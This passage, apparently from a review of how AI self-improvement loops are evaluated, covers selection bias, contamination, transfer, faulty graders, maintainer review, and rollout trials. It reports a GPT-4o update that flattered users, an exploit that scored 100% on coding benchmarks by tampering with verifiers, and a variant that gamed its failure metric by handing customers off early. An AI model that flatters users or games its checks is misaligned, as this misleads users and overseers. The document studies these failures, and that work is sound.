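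*Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports an even smaller margin. They used separate questions to improve a skill, choose between two versions and test the winner, which is sound practice. But the test score rose from 0.90625 to 0.9375, which fits 29 and 30 correct answers out of 32. One more correct answer is too little to show that the new skill is better.

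Liu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.5 could match the revised skills by making repeated attempts with the starting skill. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which is generous because a real agent would not know which attempt to submit. On a question-answering benchmark, repeated attempts scored 77.5%, almost the same as the 77.9% from a single attempt with the revised skill. On spreadsheets, they reached only 54.8%, compared with 85.8% for the revised skill, so the revised skill added something there that more attempts could not.

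All these gains are relative to a starting skill. The study does not include an agent with no skill, so it shows that revision can improve a skill but not how much the agent gains from having one. It also differs from the robot experiment in too many ways to identify what caused the opposite results. One difference that probably matters is that the validation score measured success on whole tasks, while many of the robot's tests measured a single step.

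### The same agent without its library

An admission test can show that a skill satisfied a particular checker on the cases tested. A proof checked in Isabelle goes further because it covers every case within a lemma's statement. But no test of a single skill can establish that the agent will find it among thousands of others or need it for future tasks. Those depend on the agent and the rest of the library, both of which may change after the skill is admitted.

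To find out whether a library raises success, researchers have to run the same agent without it, and one such run may not be enough. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) compares an agent that builds up a library with the same agent whose library stays empty, in four desktop applications. After the first five rounds, in which neither agent had any skills, the one with the growing library led by 5.7 to 18.6 percentage points. In the word processor Writer, it led by 11.8 points, but it had already led by 9.1 points when both libraries were empty. Subtracting the earlier lead leaves 2.7 points. In the media player VLC, the same subtraction leaves a more promising 13.9 of the 18.6 points. Each condition had only one run per application, so even the VLC result needs to be repeated.

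The tasks also have to be new. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) uses a benchmark called SkillEvolBench, which splits each family of tasks in two. The agent builds its library on three tasks, and the researchers then freeze the library and test it on three others. Without the freeze, the agent could learn during the test, and a high score could mean either that its library was already useful or that it was quick to build one.

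The agent without a library should have the same computing budget, or the comparison will have the same flaw that made LEGO-Prover look successful. If the developer wants to credit the content of the skills, it would also help to test a third agent with a library of irrelevant skills. This would show whether the gain in the Excel test, for instance, came from the skills themselves or from some other effect of working with a list of them.

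## Held-out benchmarks and the controls they need

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader. It is the most common outside check because it is easy to rerun and gives every system the same tasks. It stops being an outside check once its scores influence the loop, even if they are used only to choose which saved version to report. Chen and colleagues describe a more direct case, A-Evolve-Training, which used a public leaderboard inside its loop. Its development score reached record highs, but the external target did not improve.

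### False gains from selection

How much can selection alone raise a score? Chen and colleagues derived their example of 99 useless changes from a "null loop", in which only independent random scoring errors separate one version from another. The second version scored has a one in two chance of being the best so far, the third has a one in three chance, and so on. With N proposals, the expected number of acceptances is therefore

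1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

For 99 proposals, this comes to 4.2. If the scoring error is 2 points, the expected false gain of 2.5 standard deviations is about 5 points. An error of that size is ordinary, since a model that answers 80% of 400 questions correctly has a standard error of 2 points.

| Useless proposals | Expected acceptances | Expected false gain, 2-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 points |
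| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 points |

Most of the false gain appears early in the search, so even a short search needs a control. A loop whose changes have no real effect would still log about three or four accepted improvements.

In real loops, successive versions of a system tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If two versions differ on 5% of 400 tasks, the chance error in comparing them is about 1.1 points, compared with 2.8 points if each had an independent error of 2 points. With perfectly correlated errors, the null loop would accept nothing. Studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle's machine-learning competitions also found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. But selection effects do appear in practice. When researchers re-evaluated 23 of the best candidates from a system called Athanor, 19 had a first score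 higher than the average of their later ones.

### Fresh tasks, placebo runs and promotion rules

The simplest remedy is to choose the version to report first and then score it on fresh tasks.

Researchers can also measure the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help. This captures the correlations that the formula leaves out. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on a loop that starts from topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question, reasoning and an answer. A student copy of the model is given only the question and learns to match the next-word probabilities of a teacher copy that is given all three.

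With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the small Google model Gemma 4 E2B rose from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after training with a teacher that received reasoning and answers the model had written itself. The score reached 40.2% when the teacher received the reasoning and answer from a different question on the same topic, and 40.6% when it received no extra information. About three of the ten points therefore came from something other than the content of the self-written answers.

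A third remedy is a stricter rule for accepting changes. Standard corrections for multiple tests are not enough, because they assume that no candidate was designed using earlier results on the same data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that limits what the loop can learn from the evaluation set. The proposer can study a separate development set freely, but it learns only one thing from the evaluation set, which is the candidate, if any, that was promoted in each round.

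REUSE compares a candidate with the current system on the tasks where their results differ. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of these tasks on average. Suppose a candidate wins 120 and loses 80. The chance of at least 120 heads in 200 fair coin tosses is about 0.3%, so an ordinary test with a 5% error rate would accept the candidate.

REUSE demands more because it allows for every comparison the loop could have made. If p promotions have occurred before round t and each round offers K candidates, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C counts the ways to choose the promotion rounds. Each history leads to K new comparisons. The rule gives each comparison an error allowance of

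α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

The allowances for all possible comparisons sum to at most α, so the probability is at least 1 − α that every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the distribution the tasks are drawn from.

With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, the first allowance is 0.16%. If half of it goes to the promotion test and half to estimating the gain, the candidate with 120 wins fails. By round 50, after two promotions, the allowance is about three in a trillion. The required improvement grows much more slowly than the allowance shrinks. If two versions differ on 10% of 10,000 tasks, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 1.2 points in the first round to 2.3 in the fiftieth.

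Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that classifies types of forest cover. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. The table shows results over 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples. They measured the true gains on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | True gain, points | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs |
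|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive gain | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% risk divided equally among all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes accepted under the loosest rule were false promotions, though some may have been real improvements too small for the large test to show. The final system under that rule was still as good as the one REUSE produced, and its score on the evaluation set overstated the gain by only 0.43 points. The main benefit of REUSE here was that developers could trust each accepted change. The rule that divides the risk equally also avoided false promotions, but it rejected many useful changes when the evaluation set was small. REUSE probably did better because it is more lenient in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

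The guarantee applies only to tasks drawn from the same source as the evaluation set, scored by the same grader. It does not cover memorized answers, other kinds of tasks, or errors in the grader.

### Spurious rewards and memorized answers

Random rewards can raise a model's benchmark score, so they are not always a neutral control for reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found that training with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewards for wrong answers by 24.1. The spurious rewards often failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

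*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains mainly to contamination, meaning that the model's earlier training data included benchmark problems. Its evidence comes from an audit of MATH-500 and tests on RandomCalculation, a clean benchmark of newly generated arithmetic problems that a model cannot have memorized. Correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarizes the work as showing that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving a new problem.

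Comparing the model before and after training does not remove this effect. The original model may have seen an answer but seldom produce it, and training can then make the answer easier to retrieve. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for this by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B only part of each problem. A model that can still complete the problem and answer it has probably seen it before. After training with spurious rewards, the model did better at this on MATH-500 problems that it had newly learned to answer, but it showed no discernible improvement on LiveMathBench.

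Accuracy on the full LiveMathBench problems rose slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this to abilities the model already had, such as laying out solutions in a more standard way. The memorization pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers another explanation for the effect of random rewards. Reinforcement learning algorithms often clip updates, which limits how far one update can change the model. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. The paper argues that its training problems do not overlap with the data used to train Qwen2.5-Math. This makes memorized training problems an unlikely cause, but the test problems could still be contaminated. The paper also notes that Qwen's mathematics models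 are highly sensitive to prompt format. An unusual prompt can substantially lower the starting score, and some of the later gain may then come from the model learning the expected format.

The two explanations are compatible, since less varied outputs could make a memorized answer appear more often. The result is a warning for studies of self-generated data, many of which train Qwen models and report scores on older public mathematics problems, the most common combination of model and test. Lee and Liang's gain on the 2026 AIME is stronger evidence in this respect, because the competition took place after the Qwen3 models they trained were released. A run with random rewards is also a useful control, but only alongside a test on uncontaminated problems. On contaminated problems, a large gain from random rewards shows that something is wrong, but not how much of the gain from correct rewards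 is real.

### Gains that only partly transfer

An improved system may do well on new tasks from the same source but gain little elsewhere. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this with loops that revise an agent's harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around a model with fixed weights. A loop running on Claude Opus 4.8 improved its harness on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then tested the improved harness on 40 more tasks from the same collection and on three other benchmarks of professional work.

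The RRSI method restricts the search. It allows fewer edits per round over time, and a critic rejects edits that refer to particular tasks or answers. A change that makes the agent use more tokens must also raise the score enough to justify the extra tokens. The table compares RRSI with the same loop without these restrictions.

| Harness | Practice tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks, average | Tokens per attempt, millions |
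|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Improved without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Improved with RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted loop scored highest on its practice tasks but barely beat the original harness on the other benchmarks. Both improved harnesses scored about 89 on the new legal tasks, so choosing between them required testing on a different kind of task.

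Some of RRSI's gain may come from using 55% more tokens than the original harness. Extra tokens cannot explain all of it, since the unrestricted version used even more and gained less. Model judges scored the legal tasks and at least two of the other benchmarks, so some of the gain might also reflect what the judges favor instead of better work. Xia and colleagues addressed this with engineering design tasks that simulators grade. After being improved on one such benchmark, a harness scored 4.3 points higher on another.

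Transfer was larger for a system that rewrites its own programming agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compares its attempts at different tasks, and its attempts with those of related agents, before editing its own code. Its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it practised on, which came from the programming benchmark Polyglot. Accuracy was about the same on all 225 Polyglot tasks, so the agent's improvement was not limited to the tasks it had practised.

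The researchers then froze the agent's code and tested it on two other programming benchmarks. It gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro, from 16.7% to 26.7%, and 13.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 41.7% to 55.0%. An agent from an earlier method, given the same number of evaluations, reached 77.9% on Polyglot but fell by 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro and gained only 1.6 on Multilingual. Judging by the percentages, each test had about 60 tasks, so the 3.4-point fall is two tasks, and even the 10.0- and 13.3-point gains are less than two standard errors. Some transfer is likely because the agent improved on both benchmarks, but the exact size of the gains is uncertain. Liu and colleagues caution that their budget allowed few independent runs.

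Transfer can also fade from one round to the next. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to interpret electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The system altered real recordings to show a chosen feature, checked the altered recordings by measuring them, and wrote questions about them. The model's mistakes on a set of 3,000 feedback questions determined what it practised next.

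| Round | Fall in feedback error rate | Rise in average on seven outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | 13.1 points |
| 2 | 6.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |

Scores on the feedback set suggested nearly steady progress, but gains on the outside benchmarks almost disappeared. In the third round, four of the seven benchmark scores fell, and the average gain was 0.4 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.4 points that Wang and colleagues report for the first round's average score. The earlier gains are more convincing. In the second round, the researchers trained copies of the same model on 10,000 additional questions from different sources. Ordinary questions raised the average by 0.9 points, while questions chosen and built by the full method raised it by 3.0.

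Other signals from inside a loop can be just as uninformative. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues tracked the variance of the rewards, the model's uncertainty, and two measures of variety in its text over a 15-round R-Zero run. All four fluctuated, but none indicated the decline in accuracy on held-out problems after round 4, which regular outside testing would have caught.

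### Losses outside the trained subjects

A loop can also damage abilities that its developers did not mean to change. Sick and colleagues tested for this by training Gemma 4 E2B on different mixtures of topics from MMLU, HellaSwag (a test of everyday common sense) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on four benchmarks that supplied no topics.

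| Training topics | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | Winogrande | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and HellaSwag | −8.5 | +5.8 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | −0.7 | +3.9 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| MMLU and GSM8K | +7.6 | +5.4 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +3.9 |
| All three | −4.9 | +6.2 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

The average score rose for all four mixtures, but three of them lowered the MATH-500 score. Mathematics practice did not reliably prevent the loss, since the mixture of all three subjects included GSM8K topics and still lost 4.9 points. With 500 problems, a difference of that size could partly be chance, but the loss of 8.5 points is harder to attribute to chance. Developers should therefore examine each benchmark separately and include benchmarks in subjects both close to and distant from the trained ones.

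### New ability or better use of old ability

Sick and colleagues say that their method can only amplify knowledge the model already has, and one of their comparisons supports this. Before training, the model scored 37.5% on MMLU without step-by-step reasoning and 69.9% with it. Training raised the first score by 10.2 points but the second by only 1.2. Much of what the model appeared to learn was therefore knowledge it could already use when reasoning step by step.

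For problems with checkable answers, researchers often study this question with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct attempt.

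Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves half of the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, a large improvement for anyone who wants a single answer. But the original model solves more of the set when each problem gets 14 or more attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, it solves 99% of them, while the trained model solves only 50%.

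*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each problem, but fewer when given many. The researchers concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already reach, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) disputes that this limit applies generally. After much longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

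A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time. Guessing is much less likely to produce a valid formal proof or a program that passes thorough tests, so pass@k at large k is more meaningful for those tasks.

Results from self-generated data do not settle the dispute. Song and colleagues found the same reversal after a few rounds of self-improvement, and in Wang and colleagues' R-Zero run, both accuracy and success within eight attempts fell. Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiment better supports the idea of new ability, because self-play proved theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never did, but they did not compare it with repeated sampling from the original model. Training may well both add new ability and make existing ability more reliable, depending on its length and the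 supply of new problems. Pass@1 alone cannot distinguish these effects, but a gain in pass@1 is valuable either way to a user who needs one reliable answer.

### Faulty graders

Even a programming benchmark with executable tests can grade solutions incorrectly. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the history of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, 26 of those 500 still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

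Comparisons can still be useful despite these errors if the error rates stay the same. For example, if a test suite accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.5 points. But training can change these rates, as Zhou's experiments with model judges showed. A loop that learned to exploit all 26 faulty tasks could add up to 5.2 points to its score without fixing another bug. A worse flaw affected SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Their official verifiers ran tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and one exploit scored 100% on all three without solving a task.

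Many tasks from real use have no verifier. Veritas is a system that writes one from the task description and the starting files, without access to a reference solution or any attempt at the task. It gives a coding agent a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of rules from fields such as law and finance, and nine principles for writing checks. One principle is that a verifier should not reject a correct result for taking an unexpected form.

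Zhang and colleagues compared the generated verdicts with official ones on tasks whose official verifiers had passed a series of checks. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. If the official and generated verifiers each pass half of all attempts and agree on 90% of them, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A missing verdict counted as an error. The table compares Veritas with the best of seven other agent systems using the same model, GLM-5.2.

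| Benchmark | Best other system | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas led on all four benchmarks, but its results on the last two are too low for its verdicts to replace the official ones. The results on the first two may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers designed Veritas using those tasks. With GPT-5.6-sol, however, OpenAI's own coding agent wrote better verifiers than Veritas did on the three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

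Generated verifiers mostly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official verifiers more often accepted wrong work. An overly strict verifier discards correct training data when used as a filter, and can hide a real improvement when used as a final test. Most of the attempts in the experiment were artificial, such as a reference solution with one line missing, and real attempts may be harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the generated verifiers inside a self-improvement loop, where the system being trained could learn to exploit their mistakes.

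## Expert review and results in real use

A test suite checks whether a change to a program works in the cases the suite covers. The program's maintainers also have to understand the change, keep it working for years and make sure it doesn't break anything else. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares these two standards. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.

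### Maintainers' verdicts on code that passes tests

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all widely used Python projects. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had one attempt at a task and no chance to respond to a reviewer.

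The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub as usual, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent when they review patches, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They would have merged 68% of these. METR therefore divides every merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%.

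On this adjusted scale, the average merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, so the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts. That is 37% of the attempts that passed, a little over half the rate for human patches.

The human baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and the maintainers may have recognized some of them. But even a baseline of 55%, about two standard errors lower, would leave a gap of about 18 points.

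Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and some broke other code in the project. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's merge rate was much higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but more of its test-passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on that merge rate, though many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

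The tests seldom rejected valid patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. But when METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one task.

METR also estimated that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but it calls this weak evidence. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a flat line fitted the merge rates better than a rising one and concluded that programming ability had not improved for over a year. The data cover only five models and have wide margins of error, so they cannot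 support such a strong conclusion.

Newer models may well do better. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied on its Senior SWE-Bench, each with a "tasteful solve" on 33 tasks (34.7%). The benchmark's tasks and criteria differ from METR's, so the results are not comparable. All three models succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks, while at least one succeeded on 55.

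### Training on test-passing code

Many self-improvement loops keep or reward a program if it passes its tests. METR did not train any models, but its figures suggest how much poor code this rule would accept. Maintainers would not have merged 79% of attempts, and 35% of all attempts passed the tests but would have been rejected. If a patch counts as wrong whenever a maintainer would reject it, the tests' false positive rate was about 44% (35/79). Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers lowers the false positive rate to about 35%.

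Some of these patches would enter the training data as correct answers to problems they did not solve. Others would work but be hard to maintain, and would earn the same reward as clean code. Training on that reward would not encourage clean code, and could make a model's code worse if longer, clumsier programs pass slightly more often. A training experiment could test whether this happens. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and human developers usually revise their work after a review.

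Developers could also build maintainers' standards into the reward. According to Hyrax (2026), Cognition recruited more than 20 maintainers for a benchmark called FrontierCode. They spent over 40 hours on each task turning their judgment into explicit criteria. In June 2026, 86.6% of the best model's pull requests on the 50 hardest tasks did not meet the criteria. Such criteria would become a development signal if a developer trained on them.

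### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used users' approval as part of both the reward and the final test for an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

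OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If approval makes up 10% of the reward, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.7 to 7.2. If approval makes up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.6 to 7.1. This is a form of reward over-optimization. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's account does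 not isolate the effect of the new signal.

Before release, the model generally did well in offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions in normal use, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it.

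OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the same account, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

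After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. These volunteers could notice problems that OpenAI's staff miss, but they are self-selected, so they are a poor substitute for a random sample of users.

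### A customer-service agent trained on its own mistakes

Some customer service outcomes, such as whether a refund went through, do not depend on anyone's opinion. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that uses such outcomes at a food-delivery platform operating in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. The platform wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own cheaper model, which has 31 billion weights. It first trained the new model on past conversations, then had it serve part of the traffic and used its mistakes as training data.

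An external model inspects these conversations around the clock, and a second review must confirm each failure. The system then works out whether the failure came from the model or from a tool or written policy, which people can repair. If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision. Another external model writes a minimal correction, and a separate verifier checks it.

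For training, the model answers again from the same point. As in Sick and colleagues' loop, it learns to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself that is given extra information, which here includes an explanation of the mistake and the correction. The fifth and latest round used only 280 corrections.

Each new version then handles 559 simulated cases. A simulated customer complains, the agent looks up orders and takes actions, and a program keeps the business records. The records show a refund only if the agent issued one, whatever it told the customer. Zhang and colleagues follow the same principle in Veritas, relying on the records where they conflict with the agent's messages. To pass a case, the agent must take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and leave the records in the right state.

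The external model also inspects the simulated conversations for failures. The promotion score is the average of the pass rate and 100 minus the failure rate. A new version must score at least as high as the old one, and must then be compared with GPT-5.4 on real customers and approved by a person. The table's last column shows the new model's satisfaction rate minus GPT-5.4's over the same days.

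| Version | Simulated cases passed, % | Confirmed failures, % | Promotion score | Satisfaction gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training | 93.0 | 6.4 | 93.3 | −4.6 |
| Round 1 | 93.1 | 4.4 | 94.4 | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 94.6 | 4.7 | 94.9 | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 95.4 | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 95.2 | 4.1 | 95.5 | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 96.1 | +1.7 |

The simulated results guided promotion, so they are development signals. The round 5 model also had the best promotion score of four training variants. Failures are counted using the same inspection procedure that selects mistakes for training, though on different conversations. Some of the drop in failures could therefore reflect a better fit to the inspecting model's standards.

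Customer satisfaction, the share of ratings with four or five stars, is closer to an outside check. Jiang and colleagues kept it out of the training reward because most customers leave no rating and many ratings reflect a late courier or bad food. Satisfaction could influence promotion but not the content of the training data. In the first round, the promotion score rose by 1.1 points while the model fell further behind GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction. That setback may be due to chance, since there were few ratings in the early periods, but the simulated results did not predict it.

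The final lead of 1.7 points is not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.47 implies a 95% interval from about 3 points worse to 6 points better, and confirming a lead of this size would take roughly 15 times as many ratings. The improvement of 6.3 points since initial training is borderline significant. Jiang and colleagues describe the result as parity, which is a reasonable best estimate, but the data do not rule out a modest loss.

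Completely replacing GPT-5.4 cuts the cost per service order by 70.5% and makes the median reply 27.7% faster. The cost figure leaves out research and any extra operations staff.

One failed variant shows why relying on a single score would have been risky. Jiang and colleagues trained the round 4 model on the same corrections with direct preference optimization, and it learned to hand customers to human staff in its first turn. Its confirmed failure rate was only 1.9%, slightly lower than the final model's, because it made so few decisions, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

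### Computing saved in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve is a loop in which Google's Gemini models write programs, automatic evaluators score them, and a database supplies promising programs for later prompts. It produced a scheduling rule for Borg, which manages computing jobs in Google's data centres. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve* reports that a simulator built from past workloads scored the candidate rules during the search. The external measure was the amount of computing saved in the real data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

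The amount of capacity a scheduling rule frees is much harder to inflate than a satisfaction rating, because it doesn't depend on how persuasive the rule seems. It still depends on an estimate of how much capacity would have been wasted under the old rule, and Google owns the data.

AlphaEvolve also shows why researchers should measure the final outcome as well as the component that a loop optimizes. It made one calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, but this reduced total training time by only 1%, evidently because the calculation accounted for about a twentieth of that time.

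Later examples in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) include a 20% reduction in unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database, and delivery routes that save the company FM Logistic more than 15,000 kilometres a year. Google DeepMind chose these as its most significant results. They show that programs produced by the loop can work outside it, but not how often programs that do well in a simulator perform worse than expected in real use.

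### Staged releases and randomized trials

A measurement from real use means little without a comparison. CARE's satisfaction ratings can change because of the weather or a new refund policy, so Jiang and colleagues compare each version only with GPT-5.4 over the same days. Such comparisons can become harder to arrange as people come to depend on AI. METR (2026) found that its latest experiment on developers' productivity had become unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse may benefit most from AI, so the experiment probably understates the benefit.

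Companies can reply that they can run good comparisons. They can release a model first to a small, randomly chosen share of users and stop if the results are bad. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in outcomes too large to be chance is due to the model. Starting with a small group also limits how many people a bad version can harm.

GPT-4o is a hard case for this reply because OpenAI did run a small user trial before the release. The trial recorded approval ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had already rewarded approval ratings, so the trial could show that people liked the model, but not whether flattery was the reason. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's terms, the final grader shared the training signal's bias, and better randomization would not have removed it.

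Nobody had made flattery one of the outcomes, so more users would not have solved the problem either. If reviewers who did not know which version produced each conversation had marked the flattering answers, they would have needed about 43,000 conversations from each group to detect a rise in flattery from 1% to 1.2% of conversations. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's traffic. CARE, by contrast, has a suitable measure but too few ratings.

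A slower release would probably have reduced the harm. The problem became clear three days after the rollout began, when all users had already had access to the update for two days. Holding it at 1% of users for a week would have spared most users if the same warning signs had appeared at that scale. The expert testers, whose judgment was not part of the reward, did notice something before any wide release. But OpenAI does not report in its account how often such doubts turn out to be groundless, so it is hard to know how much weight they deserved at the time. Some harms, such as growing emotional reliance on a chatbot, may also take months to develop, and a trial of a few days would miss them even with a perfect comparison group.

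## How often published studies use outside checks

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system gets better at improving itself, so each round of changes helps it make better changes in the next. Using the term implies a claim about how the system improves as well as about the finished system. In their October 2026 audit, Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted how often papers that use the term report the tests needed to support that claim.

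### How the audit worked

The researchers searched titles and abstracts on the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, and found 173 records posted by October 17, 2026. They excluded surveys, position papers, pure theory, and benchmarks that didn't include an improving system. A study qualified if it ran a loop that used an AI system's outputs, evaluations or experience to propose and keep changes, and if it evaluated the result. Studies of loops that failed also qualified. This left 114 studies, including 90 in which the system's developers call it recursively self-improving. The main counts cover these 90. In the other 24, the idea appears only as motivation.

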